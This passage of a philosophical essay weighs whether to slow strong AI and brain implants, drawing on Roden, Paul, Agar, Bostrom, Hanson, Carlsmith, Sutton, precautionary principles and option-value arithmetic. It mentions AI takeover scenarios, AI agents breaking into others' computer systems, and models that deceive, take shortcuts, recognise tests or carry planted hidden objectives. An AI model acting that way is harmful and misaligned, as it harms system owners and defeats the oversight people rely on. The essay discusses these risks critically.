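Roden argues that we can't resolve the impasse in advance by thinking about it, because a disconnection would be *diachronically emergent*. This means it would result from a process that takes time, and nobody could infer the result from how the process started without letting it run. In an earlier abstract, *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*, he allows that a simulation might give the answer, but suspects that any simulation powerful enough could itself set off a singularity.

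This kind of emergence surprises people only once, because after seeing a process produce a result, they can predict that similar processes will produce it again. Roden concludes that we would be better able to judge posthumans after a disconnection, and that anyone with an interest in judging them therefore has an interest in bringing a disconnection about. In the abstract, he goes further and calls for "an affirmative ethic of radical self-alteration". He prefers becoming posthuman to watching others do it, because those who become posthuman may be able to shape posthuman life.

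Making posthumans in order to judge them would be pointless if humans could never understand them. Roden argues that no being is uninterpretable in principle. A posthuman could be permanently beyond human understanding only if the inability to understand it were part of a human essence, and he has argued that humans have no essence. The technology that made posthumans might also make intermediaries who could think like both humans and posthumans and explain each to the other.

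But a limit on understanding can be real without being essential. We don't need a theory of the essence of goldfish to know that no goldfish will ever follow a novel. Roden accepts that posthumans might be incomprehensible to anyone who had not been altered to a similar degree. The people who did understand them might then be so different from us that their verdict would tell us little about what *we* should want.

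By 2018 Roden had become less confident about interpretation. He imagined a "hyperplastic" agent that could make arbitrarily fine changes to its own body. If nobody can infer a mind's beliefs and desires from its physical state, such an agent could never tell which of them its next change would remove, so it would have no use for the concepts of belief and desire. We rely on those concepts to understand one another, so we would find the agent unintelligible. Roden says that hyperplasticity may not be possible in a world like ours. But he now also doubts that anyone has criteria for recognising a disconnection when it happens. This makes his earlier advice harder to follow, because people can't learn much from an experiment if they don't know whether it has taken place.

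### When the first trial is the last

A more basic problem with the step from judging posthumans to making them is that people who make no posthumans have none to account for. Similarly, a company that sells a drug has a duty to learn its side effects. If the only way to learn them were to give the drug to everyone on Earth, the duty would not be a reason to do that, because the company could choose not to sell the drug.

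Roden replies that people may already be on the way to a disconnection without knowing it, because nobody can tell which research leads there. In the nineteenth century, Boole and Frege worked on formal languages that later became the basis of computer programming, and nobody at the time could have foreseen that result. Making sure to avoid a disconnection would mean giving up almost all technology. This is a good argument against ignoring posthumans, but running an unknown risk in the course of ordinary research is very different from aiming for a disconnection.

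Learning by doing also works much better when people can stop. Suppose that a posthuman future has one chance in five of being good. A good one is worth 1 unit a year for a hundred years, and a bad one costs 1 unit a year. If people can end a bad one after the first year, the expected value of trying is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 1 = 19.2

If they can't end it, the expected value is

0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60

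The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is large whatever numbers one picks. If the trial can be reversed, it is worth making when the chance of a good future is above about 1%, but if it can't be, the chance has to be above 50%.

By definition, a disconnected being can survive without human support, so people could not end the experiment by withdrawing that support. Some disconnections can still be reversed. For example, people can catch a feral cat even though it can live without them. Disconnection would be permanent if the being were also more powerful than people, and superintelligent AI is the obvious way to create such a being. A first trial with such a system might teach people a great deal about posthumans, but too late for them to use the knowledge.

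Roden also understates how much can be known in advance. He argues, reasonably, that only a working prototype can prove for certain that a technology is feasible. But physicists knew a good deal about what an atomic bomb would do before anyone had built one. Similarly, people may be able to tell whether a particular system would need their land, or had tried to deceive its testers, without knowing what a posthuman life would feel like.

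He says that disconnection may happen gradually, which suggests a safer way to learn about posthumans. People could take a small step, look at the result, and continue only if they liked it and could still turn back. Blackford (2021), a philosopher sympathetic to radical change, recommends this approach to human enhancement in *Destiny and Desire*. He wants people to reach radical change through moderate enhancements, with "successive stocktakes" and decisions along the way. Implants suit this plan because they change one person at a time and surgeons can often remove them. Strong AI suits it only as long as developers can examine each system before it helps to build the next one, so learning about posthumans this way would require some pacing.

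### Vampires and durians

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied the same problem in ordinary life. In *Becoming a Vampire* (2014), Paul imagines that you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have already done it. They drink only the blood of farm animals and say that life has a meaning it never had before, but that they can't explain it to a mere human. Their enthusiasm is hard to weigh because they now have the preferences of vampires.

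Paul calls an experience *transformative* if it teaches a person something they could not have learned without it and also changes what they care about. Her real-life examples include having a first child, and a man deaf since birth deciding whether to get a cochlear implant, which sends signals from a microphone to the hearing nerve. He has to decide without knowing what hearing is like, and if he has built his life around the Deaf community, the decision may change much of what he values. This is already a choice about a neural implant, although a restorative one.

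She explains the difficulty in terms of decision theory, which tells people to choose the option with the highest expected value:

expected value = sum of (probability of each outcome × value of that outcome)

Paul has never eaten durian, a fruit that some people love and others find disgusting. At breakfast in Thailand, she could choose between durian and pineapple, which she knows and likes. She can give the pineapple a value, say 6 out of 10. However hard she thinks, she can't give one to the taste of durian, so she can't choose by comparing the two values.

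She could use other people's reactions. If half of those who try durian rate it 10 and half rate it 0, the average is 5 and she should have the pineapple. Paul accepts that people can decide this way but finds it unsatisfying for life's big choices, where people want to know what the experience would be like for *them*. She proposes asking whether you want to discover who you would become as a vampire, rather than whether you would enjoy being one.

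This is close to Roden's conclusion, since both make discovery a reason for going ahead. That reason is much more convincing in Paul's cases, because someone who becomes a vampire mostly takes the risk for herself, and Paul sets moral questions aside. Whoever creates a superintelligence takes the risk for everybody, including people who have no wish to discover anything. There are also no earlier cases to average over. Blackford calls radical enhancement "doubly unknown" because it would be transformative and nobody has been through it, so people considering it can't watch those who have already done it, as a student considering medicine can watch doctors at work.

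Paul's argument also applies better to good outcomes than to the worst ones. People can decide to avoid drowning without knowing what it is like. Similarly, if machines killed everyone, no one would be left to have a new experience, so people can judge that outcome by the values they have now. Her problem arises for futures in which people survive and change, because they may judge such a future differently before and after the change.

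### Judging by human values

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks we should judge a posthuman future by human values, and that radical enhancement would be a mistake by those values. He calls his position species-relativism. *The Species-Relativist Argument* (2011) quotes a passage from his book *Humanity's End* in which he writes that an experience or way of life that one species rightly values may be worth nothing to another. Agar thinks radical enhancement would probably create beings of another species. Their lives might be excellent by their own standards but would lack much of what humans rightly care about, so he concludes that humans have no good reason to seek such lives.

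Agar accepts *moderate* enhancement, which raises abilities to levels within or close to what humans can already reach, such as giving someone the speed of an elite athlete. He rejects *radical* enhancement, which would go far beyond Albert Einstein's intellect or the lifespan of Jeanne Calment, who lived to 122. His objection doesn't apply to the implants now in trials, which help people with paralysis type and speak.

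Blackford doubts that the idea of species adds much to the argument. Agar uses the biologists' definition of a species as a population whose members can breed with each other but not with outsiders, and he expects enhancement to create a barrier to breeding. Blackford replies that people who didn't age might well prefer to marry each other, much as rich people in Hollywood do, and still belong to the same species as everyone else. Agar's strongest worries don't depend on such a barrier. He fears, for example, that people who could live for a thousand years would become terrified of accidents and lose their attachment to the people and causes they now love, which would be bad whether or not they were still human. The definition is even less useful for strong AI, which doesn't breed.

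Another difficulty is that human values may not favour staying human. Blackford points out that people in many societies resent their limits, and that wanting to escape old age is a very human wish. Agar accepts that people want longer lives and better minds, but he thinks they would get these at the expense of things they value more. This fear is reasonable, but it is a prediction about particular enhancements, so it needs evidence about each one and can't rest on the general idea that what humans value is tied to being human.

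Bostrom (2003) also judges by present human values but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In *Transhumanist Values*, he uses the philosopher David Lewis's theory that something is a value for you if you would want to want it, provided you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking about it as clearly as possible. A person who has never heard music may not want it, but it can still be one of their values in this sense. Some features of posthuman life may be like that, and we could then pursue them out of loyalty to our own values.

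In *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, Bostrom (2008) tries to make becoming posthuman attractive with a story in which each stage seems good to the person who has reached the one before it. At first you feel stronger, remember names, follow difficult arguments and feel more warmly towards the people you love. You watch less television and take up the saxophone. Much later, after helping to invent new forms of art, you celebrate your 170th birthday and talk with your friends in a language that can express thoughts no unaltered human could have.

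He compares this with growing up. A small child can't understand adult life and will lose interest in most of what she now loves, but nobody thinks she would be better off staying three years old. Some object that such a person would no longer be you, and he replies that becoming an adult is just as great a change. He thinks a person's identity is safest if the change is gradual, they freely choose each step, and they keep their old abilities, their memories and many of their relationships.

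The comparison with childhood assumes that the process ends well. We know that most children become adults who are glad to have grown up, and we approve of the result because we are adults ourselves. Lewis's test has a similar weakness. It depends on what you would want if you were perfectly acquainted with posthuman life, but if Paul is right, getting acquainted with it might change what you want, and your answer could reflect tastes that the experience had produced. The test defines what it would mean for posthuman life to be good by our values, but we can't carry it out until somebody has lived that life.

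People's present opinions are not much help either. Bostrom cites a survey in which only 27% of people said they would like to live to 100 or older. Yet in the same survey, 64% said that reaching that age would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and a life without cigarettes, alcohol or stress. If answers about twenty extra years depend so much on the wording, answers about becoming a different kind of being can't be very reliable.

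Bostrom's claims are also more modest than his title suggests. He argues that *some* posthuman lives would be very good and that becoming posthuman *could* be good for most people, but he expressly sets aside the risks, the costs and the effects on society. Someone can therefore accept the paper and still want to slow down. In the 2003 essay, Bostrom himself calls safety from human extinction the most fundamental requirement of the project.

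Bostrom's argument applies mainly to people who change, and so more to brain-machine interfaces than to AI, because a human being might become posthuman through implants but would not become a separate artificial mind. He imagines killing the world's population painlessly and replacing it with six billion similar people. He thinks this would plainly be wrong, because "Human beings are not disposable", and he objects to replacing humans with posthumans for the same reason. The machines that replaced us might have wonderful lives, but we would get none of the benefits he describes.

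### Whether AI is only another generation

Robin Hanson thinks that people exaggerate the difference between artificial successors and natural ones. Hanson (2023), in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, argues that our descendants were never going to share our values, even without AI. He makes three assumptions:

1. Human culture can take very different forms.
2. Over the last hundred thousand years, cultures have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy.
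3. That pace will rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

It follows that our descendants will soon have values very different from ours. If this happens fast enough, some of us will still be alive and in conflict with more powerful people. Hanson thinks this is uncomfortably close to the usual story of an AI takeover. The main differences are that the AI descendants come from "metal and math", that they change even faster, and that a single AI would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans.

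Robin Hanson suspects that most people have always feared change and would have voted against much of what we now call progress if they had seen it coming. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he writes that fears of AI "expand to fill the vacuum" left by ignorance. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that people should leave their artificial descendants free to choose what they become.

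Hanson's second assumption is fairly safe, and the third is a disputable forecast. The first is true but may not be enough to support his conclusion. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes a debate in which Hanson's opponent suggested that human values change on the surface while a core, such as wanting to be happy, stays much the same. She said an AI could have any values at all, but humans, as biological creatures, perhaps could not. Hanson answered that the ancients didn't care much about happiness. But people in every known culture have loved their children and disliked pain. Human values have varied a great deal within a range, and nobody knows whether the values of AI systems will stay inside it.

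The philosopher Joe Carlsmith replies to Hanson in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* He agrees that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but says that some differences do justify fear. If Bob likes to murder people and you don't, you aren't a bigot for wanting to keep Bob away from power. Hanson therefore has to show that AIs would be no more likely than future humans to kill people or to fill the world with things of no value.

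Hanson thinks so because he expects companies to design AIs to fit into human jobs, and expects laws and incentives to restrain AIs as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks Hanson gives too little argument for either claim. A system can do a human job very well without having human values, and laws may not protect people if AIs have most of the real power. The attacks by AI agents on outside systems in 2026 support the first objection, since developers had trained those models to be useful workers.

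Carlsmith takes more seriously the other half of Hanson's argument, which is that human values will drift until our descendants build a world we would find worthless. Hanson concludes that we should worry less about AI. Carlsmith points out that we could just as well conclude that we should worry about our human descendants too, and try to influence what they will value.

Hanson's supporters might say that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make us more like themselves. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have their own values. If we accidentally created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad that we had not interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, after learning all the facts and thinking hard. Aristotle, for example, defended slavery. If someone could have shown him why it was wrong,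 he would have been glad that later generations abolished it, and stopping them would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't give this answer, because he denies that reasoning did much to change values. If he is right, the Greeks might have been horrified by us even after careful thought, and it is hard to see why their example should reassure us about the future. Carlsmith suspects that Hanson exaggerates how horrified they would have been.

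His test is useful beyond this dispute because it shows how little later approval proves. The vampires, for example, approve of being vampires. Blackford is glad that earlier generations could not foresee, and so did not prevent, the loss of many sexual taboos, but he is judging by values that the change helped to produce. We learn more by asking whether people today, if they fully understood a future, would endorse the way it came about. They often can't answer, but they can rule out some futures. Very few would endorse one in which machines killed them, even if the machines were satisfied afterwards.

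Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling the values of later generations. He argues that steering which kind of mind comes into existence is not brainwashing, because nobody yet exists to be brainwashed. But he thinks this argument applies less well to present AI systems, because developers reshape them during training rather than creating them with the right values from scratch. Slowing down would at least give people time to find out whether these systems have interests of their own before doing much more of this reshaping.

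### Wanting a successor

Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, is the best known of those who would welcome a future that belongs to AI. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with Patel, he argues that control will inevitably pass to AI or to humans augmented by it. His reasons are that no single authority or shared view governs humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton encourages people to feel positive about this. He says that we can choose to see the machines as our offspring and take pride in them, and that he is open to change partly because he thinks humanity's record is poor.

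Even if succession is inevitable, it need not be good, and Sutton accepts that it could turn out well or badly. People care a great deal about when and how they die, even though death is inevitable. Calling the machines our offspring also does little to show that succession would be good, because parents can love a child and still want to know whether he is violent before they give him the house keys.

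Sutton also describes the change as a move from things that copy themselves to designed intelligence, "intelligence that we do understand how it works". Such understanding would be an advantage over human children, whom nobody designs, but even the developers of today's systems only partly understand them. Sutton regards large language models as a dead end, so he may have different machines in mind. If so, people who accept his hopeful picture should want to wait for those machines.

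Others share Sutton's view. In September 2025 Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, held a symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that people would want it to replace humanity. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool that helps humans flourish. Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

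*The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggests that such views spread because they relieve people who feel torn about building or living with a technology that might replace them. These people can decide that humans are cruel, irrational apes who would be no great loss. This may be true of some people who hold these views, but it is the same kind of argument as Hanson's claim that opponents of these views are merely afraid of change. Both explain why people might hold a belief without showing that it is false.

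A stronger objection is that judging a successor worthy requires a test of worthiness. Even Faggella, in a conversation with Wright (2026), discussed kinds of succession that people should avoid. One would be a future run by machines that feel nothing. They might fill the galaxy with extraordinary engineering, but many people, including many with no prejudice against machines, would see little value in it if no one was there to enjoy it. Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is conscious, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any.

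If Roden is right, people can't apply such a test until the successor exists, and by then it may be too late to reject it. Someone who wants a worthy successor therefore has a strong reason not to hurry. A poor successor might permanently take the place of a better one, and the people who could have told the difference would no longer be in charge.

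## When ignorance is a reason to wait

Supporters of slowing down say that nobody knows what greater minds would do, so developers should wait. Some sceptics conclude from the same ignorance that there is nothing to worry about yet. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, put this second argument in its own category and mention the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thought the future too uncertain for such concerns to mean much. They answer that something can be hard to predict without being impossible to prepare for. That seems right, but people can prepare by doing research or making emergency plans, without slowing development. Supporters of delay therefore also need a rule for choosing under ignorance, and the best-known candidate is the precautionary principle.

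### Weak and strong precaution

The precautionary principle, which comes from environmental law, is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved harm. The standard example of the weak form is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under the declaration, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, describes a stronger form, in which uncertainty is itself a reason to act, and we must take serious measures to prevent any serious harm we cannot rule out.

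The weak form rules out only one reason for refusing to slow AI, that the danger is unproven. A government that accepts it can still refuse because slowing would cost too much or wouldn't work. The strong form does lead to step 4 of the argument, that we should slow these technologies down, so it needs a much better defence.

Some versions of the precautionary principle shift the burden of proof. Roden says every version puts a heavier burden on people who want to go ahead with a dangerous activity than on people who want to stop it. If he is right that nobody can infer what posthumans will be like before they exist, nobody who wants to create them can meet that burden, and requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban.

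It is also unclear when the strong form applies. A decision rule states when people are rationally required to act. Carter and Peterson cite the European Union's main treaty as an example of the principle in this form, but they find its wording unhelpfully vague, since a "possible danger" could be almost anything.

### Gardiner's conditions

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried to make the strong form more precise in *A core precautionary principle* (2006). He based it on *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. On its own, maximin gives absurd results. The economist John Harsanyi imagined a New Yorker with two job offers, a tedious one at home and an excellent one in Chicago that required a flight. The plane might crash, so by maximin the New Yorker should take the tedious job.

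Gardiner therefore restricted maximin to decisions that meet certain conditions, most of which he took from John Rawls's theory of justice:

1. The people deciding have no reliable information about how likely the outcomes are.
2. They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they could not accept.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic, and not just conceivable.

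Harsanyi's traveller doesn't meet the first two of Gardiner's conditions for using maximin, because plane crashes are known to be rare and the better job matters a great deal. *There is no core to precaution* denies that the many versions of the precautionary principle share a core of this kind. But Gardiner's conditions can still be a good guide to when maximin makes sense, even if they don't capture what everyone means by precaution.

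Strong AI comes close to meeting the first condition, since there are no earlier superintelligences from which to estimate a failure rate. It clearly meets the third, because one possible outcome is that everyone dies. Whether it meets the fourth is more debatable. In 2026 AI agents broke into real computer systems without permission, and OpenAI is openly trying to automate AI research. This makes a loss of control realistic enough to plan for, but causing human extinction would take systems far more capable than those agents.

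The second condition is the hardest to meet. Strong AI might cure many diseases, and people who have those diseases care very much about that gain, so permanent relinquishment seems unlikely to meet the condition. A pause is more likely to meet it because most of the gains would still arrive later. A short delay can therefore meet Gardiner's conditions even when a permanent ban on the same technology does not.

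The second condition also requires the cautious option to guarantee a tolerable outcome. A world without strong AI would still have nuclear weapons and engineered diseases. If human extinction is a realistic outcome with or without AI, both options have the same worst case and maximin can't rank them. People would have to estimate which option makes extinction more likely, but maximin is supposed to work without such estimates.

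Present brain-machine interfaces meet almost none of the conditions for waiting. Surgeons can estimate the risks of an operation from earlier ones. Harrell, who could hardly communicate without his implant, has a great deal to gain. The worst outcome is terrible, but it falls mainly on a patient who has agreed to the risk. An elite of unstoppable enhanced humans might be unacceptable to everyone else, but nobody has shown how devices that help people type could realistically lead to one.

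### The risks of precaution

The most common objection to the strong form is that it defeats itself. Almost any policy might lead to a catastrophe, so a rule against risking catastrophe forbids every policy, including precautions. A ban on AI research, for example, might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a deadly pandemic. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the principle seems to give guidance only because people apply it to the dangers they already have in mind and overlook others.

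Roden, following the philosopher Allen Buchanan, applies the objection to relinquishment. A rule against any choice with uncertain long-term effects would forbid both developing technologies that might lead to posthumans and giving them up. People depend on technical systems to stay alive, and nobody knows how a society that abandoned whole lines of research would fare in the long run.

This objection defeats a rule that applies whenever harm is even barely possible. It is much weaker against a rule that requires some evidence, because the evidence of harm from acting and from waiting may not be equally good. For example, we can ask whether there is more reason to expect a catastrophe from building superintelligence next year or from building it five years later. Sunstein himself accepted a narrower principle against catastrophe, for cases where the worst outcomes are extremely bad and nobody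 can say how likely they are.

Roden also thinks the precautionary principle should require reasonable evidence of possible harm. Regulators would then "flag" activities that might lead to bad posthuman outcomes. But he expects this evidence to appear only when a technology is about to produce posthumans, and he concludes that a sensible version of the principle is compatible with trying to create them.

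If warnings come late, people have a reason to approach slowly, as a driver does in fog, so the conclusion doesn't follow. Roden wrote before large language models existed, and some of the evidence he expected to come late has come early, since AI agents have already attacked other people's computers.

Max More, who rejected Joy's call for relinquishment in 2000, later proposed a *proactionary principle* to replace the precautionary one. It starts from the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on people who want restrictions. More wanted governments to judge risks by the available science rather than public fear, to count the benefits a restriction would prevent, and to keep restrictions proportionate to the danger. His complaint that precaution hides its own downsides is fair.

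The weakness of More's proposal is that it relies on people learning from mistakes. This works well for implants. Neuralink's surgeons improved their operation because of what went wrong with Arbaugh's threads, and waiting would have taught them less. But a society can't learn from a mistake that ends it, so freedom to experiment is a much better default for technologies whose failures are small and reversible. He could accept restrictions on other technologies if the evidence were strong enough, but his burden of proof makes that evidence hard to provide in time.

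### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Buchak avoids the self-defeat objection by counting every outcome but giving the worse ones extra weight. She argues that people can reasonably disagree about how much extra. In one of her examples, a student can go to law school, with a 99% chance of a career worth 1, or to music school, with a 10% chance of a career worth 10. Failure at either is worth nothing. The expected values are 0.99 and 1, so music is slightly better under ordinary decision theory. A cautious student might still sensibly choose law, because they have only one life.

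For a gamble with two possible outcomes, her rule is

value = worse outcome + r(q) × (better outcome − worse outcome)

Here q is the probability of the better outcome, and the function r represents the person's attitude to risk. If r(q) = q, the rule gives the ordinary expected value. Buchak illustrates a cautious attitude with r(q) = q², which gives the better outcome less weight than its probability. Music school is then worth only 0.1, while law school is still worth about 0.98.

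Suppose, for illustration, that building strong AI is worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it ends in disaster, and that never building it is worth 0. A person who goes by expected value should build it if the chance of disaster is below about 9.1%. For a person with Buchak's cautious attitude, the limit is about 4.7%. If the chance of disaster is 5%, the two can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether to build it, because the first values the attempt at 45 and the second at about −7.

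Buchak argues that when we don't know how someone feels about risk, we should be as cautious on their behalf as a reasonable person could be. She writes about climate policy, where the people affected include future generations, but her argument also seems to fit strong AI. A company that builds a superintelligence risks the lives of billions of people who never told it how much risk they would accept. A patient who wants an implant, by contrast, can say how much risk they are willing to take.

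Buchak also points out that attitudes to risk matter less when people can repeat a gamble many times. One coin flip for ten dollars or nothing is risky compared with a certain four dollars, but a thousand such flips are almost sure to average about five dollars each. Implants are a little like the thousand flips, because doctors can treat many patients and stop if too many do badly, but the first superintelligence might be a gamble people can take only once.

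Her approach doesn't depend on ignorance. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes *ambiguity aversion*, which means deciding as if the odds were unfavourable when nobody can give precise probabilities, from *risk avoidance*, which means giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. If researchers could show that the chance of disaster was exactly 5%, an ambiguity-averse person might stop worrying, but a risk-avoidant person might still refuse to build the technology.

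### Whether the unknowns cancel out

Someone might reply that unknown harms and unknown benefits cancel out. If a superintelligence is as likely to do something unimaginably good as something unimaginably bad, we can ignore both possibilities and decide based on what we know, such as the value of new medicines.

Philosophers have studied this reply in work on *cluelessness*, the problem that most effects of an action lie too far in the future for anyone to foresee. In James Lenman's example from 2000, a bandit in ancient Germany spares a pregnant woman, and a hundred generations later one of her descendants is Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and her descendants were no more likely to include a tyrant than a great benefactor. In a case like that, it does seem reasonable to assume that the unknown effects cancel out.

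Hilary Greaves calls this *simple* cluelessness and contrasts it with *complex* cluelessness, where there are specific reasons to expect important effects in both directions and nobody knows how to weigh them. Strong AI is a complex case, because the reasons to fear it include developers' poor control of present systems and the reasons to hope for it include the diseases it might cure. These reasons are not symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they balance.

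That answers the reply but doesn't establish the case for slowing down, because the distant effects of a delay are just as hard to weigh. A pause might give researchers the time they need or let someone more reckless take the lead. If people can't conclude that they should build because of complex cluelessness, they can't conclude that they should wait either.

The economics of irreversible loss offers a better answer. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a piece of wild land when its value as wilderness is uncertain. People who leave the land alone can still develop it later, but they can't get the wilderness back once they have developed it. So if they expect to learn more, they have a reason to wait even if they are neither pessimistic nor averse to risk. Economists call the value of keeping such a choice open *option value*.

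Waiting can be better than acting now even if the possible harms and benefits balance perfectly, provided that people can learn which to expect. Suppose a technology has an equal chance of being worth 100 or −100, and that waiting would shrink either value by 5%. Building it now has an expected value of 0. If waiting would reveal which of the two it is, people could build it only in the good case, so waiting would have an expected value of half of 95, or 47.5.

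### What a delay would have to teach

A delay rarely reveals everything, so the next calculation lets it reveal only some of the disasters. It is again an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate. Success is worth 100 and disaster −1,000, as before, and waiting costs 5% of value. Let p be the chance of disaster if people build now, and d the share of disasters that a delay would expose in advance. People would abandon the systems that study had exposed, and waiting is worth

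0.95 × [100(1 − p) − 1,000p(1 − d)]

If this comes out negative, they should not build even after the delay, and waiting is worth 0.

At a 10% chance of disaster, building now is worth 90 − 100 = −10. If a delay exposes half the disasters, the chance of disaster falls to 5%, and waiting is worth 0.95 × (90 − 50) = 38. The table gives the other cases.

| Chance of disaster | Build now | Wait, expose none | Wait, expose a fifth | Wait, expose half |
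|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 78 | 74.1 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| 10% | −10 | 0 | 9.5 | 38 |
| 50% | −450 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the chance of disaster is 2%, the choice depends on how much people would learn by waiting. Waiting is better than building now if it exposes half the disasters and very slightly worse if it exposes a fifth. At 10%, people should not build now whatever they expect to learn, and they would have a reason to build later only if they learned something. At 50%, building would make sense only if they first exposed more than nine-tenths of the disasters.

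The calculation also assumes that researchers never mistake a safe system for a dangerous one. If the same delay let them identify half the dangerous systems but also led them to abandon a fifth of the safe ones, waiting would be worth about 65 at a 2% risk of disaster, compared with 78 for building now. At a 10% risk, waiting would be worth about 21, which is more than building now. A delay for crude safety tests can therefore be worthwhile if the risk is high enough.

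Nobody knows the value of d for strong AI. Three of four teams found the hidden objective in the auditing experiment, but researchers had planted it, so the result doesn't mean that a delay would expose three-quarters of disasters.

Some sceptics have argued that early research would teach almost nothing. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared designing safety measures for strong AI before anyone understands it to engineering airbags "before we've thought of the idea of cars". This worry was reasonable in 2015, when he said this. A ten-year pause starting in 1990 would probably have taught people very little about language models, which did not exist in anything like their present form. The worry is less convincing now that researchers can study systems that deceive, take shortcuts and recognise tests. But the first superintelligence may differ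 from these systems in ways that make some of what researchers learn useless.

How much people learn during a delay also depends on what they stop doing. They would learn the least under relinquishment, because few people study a technology that everyone has abandoned. They could learn a good deal during a pause in training larger models if researchers kept studying the existing ones. Pacing would also let researchers examine slightly more capable systems, but it would carry some of the risk.

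For implants, the arguments mostly favour going ahead with small trials. The main unknowns are how long the devices last and how they affect the people who use them. Researchers can only learn this from patients who have the devices, so slowing the trials would also slow the learning. The case for delay is stronger between a trial and widespread sale, especially for stimulators that might change what people want, since those effects could take years to appear.

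### Answers that come too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, wants to pause AI development now rather than wait for better evidence. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), he puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He gives this rough estimate because several basic disagreements about AI remain open, and he doesn't expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course.

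Irving is describing what will happen if development continues, and a pause would allow more time to find the answers. The prediction that they will come too late therefore need not conflict with the case for option value, which depends on learning something during the delay. Some questions, such as whether a monitor can detect deception in today's models, may need only more work, and a pause could give researchers time to answer them before the danger arrives.

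Other questions may be answerable only by building the system. One might be how a superintelligence would behave once people could no longer switch it off. A pause of any length would not help with these. Irving's argument for stopping can still hold, because at anything like a 50% risk, not building is the better choice in the table, whatever people expect to learn. But a pause in which people learn nothing gives them no reason to resume, and it would slowly turn into relinquishment. Anyone who asks for a *temporary* halt should be able to say which questions it would answer.

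Some opponents of a pause think that even a temporary one would become permanent. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that recent progress has depended on a rush of investment, and that restarting would be difficult once the momentum had gone. On this view, a pause would probably lead to an AI winter, a long period of little funding or progress, and so remove the option of developing strong AI later, which waiting was meant to preserve.

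In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) finds it strange to fear that delaying strong AI would mean never getting it. If strong AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people are unlikely to forget about it forever. She compares the fear to that of someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again.

Grace seems right that a permanent halt is unlikely. Investors came back after both earlier AI winters, one in the 1970s and one that began in the late 1980s. Even wolajacy expects computer hardware to keep improving, which would make each later attempt cheaper. Wolajacy's argument better supports the idea that a two-year pause might last ten years, which would raise the loss from waiting well above 5%.

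In the illustration, if waiting exposes half the disasters and the risk of disaster is 2%, waiting stops being the better choice once the chance of a permanent halt exceeds about 7%. At a 10% risk, waiting is still worth 19 even if the chance of a permanent halt is 50%. The objection that a halt might be permanent is therefore strongest for people who already think AI is fairly safe. It is also stronger for wolajacy, who regards never building superintelligence as a disaster in itself and so would not value a permanent halt at 0.

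### Keeping options open

The research organisation RAND started from a similar list of unknowns but reached a different conclusion. According to Clark's (2026) summary in *Import AI 473*, RAND advises the United States to adopt a "Freedom of Action" strategy, which means spending money now so that it can choose between very different policies later. RAND considers seven such policies, including American dominance, a verified global moratorium, and hardened settlements in case everything else fails.

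The choice among these options depends on five unknowns. The first is how close the danger is. If it is close, RAND favours policies that buy time and build defences. The case for acceleration is stronger if the danger is distant or if people would be in more danger without advanced AI. The other unknowns are whether humans and AI systems can coexist stably, whether countries can agree on restraint, whether one country could gain a decisive lead, and whether governments could suppress dangerous projects elsewhere.

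In the calculation above, people preserve option value by not building. RAND instead wants the government to preserve the option of stopping, by investing in ways to monitor advanced AI at home and abroad, technology to verify international agreements, and emergency plans for a crisis. None of this requires anyone to slow down yet. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also aim to maximise long-term options, and they state that their strategy does not restrict the pace of progress.

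Much of this preparation is worth doing whether or not one supports a pause. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, compares present American policy to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its brakes. People who want to stop now also need this preparation, because a pause that nobody can verify may not last.

But the ability to stop is useful only if governments recognize the danger in time. If Irving is right that the decisive evidence will come too late, a government could develop that ability and never use it. RAND's strategy would be more convincing if it included triggers that governments chose in advance, such as a particular degree of automation in AI research, so that they could decide to stop before everyone agreed about the danger. Some of the options also conflict, since a country that races ahead to keep the option of dominance may make its rivals less willing to agree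 to a moratorium.

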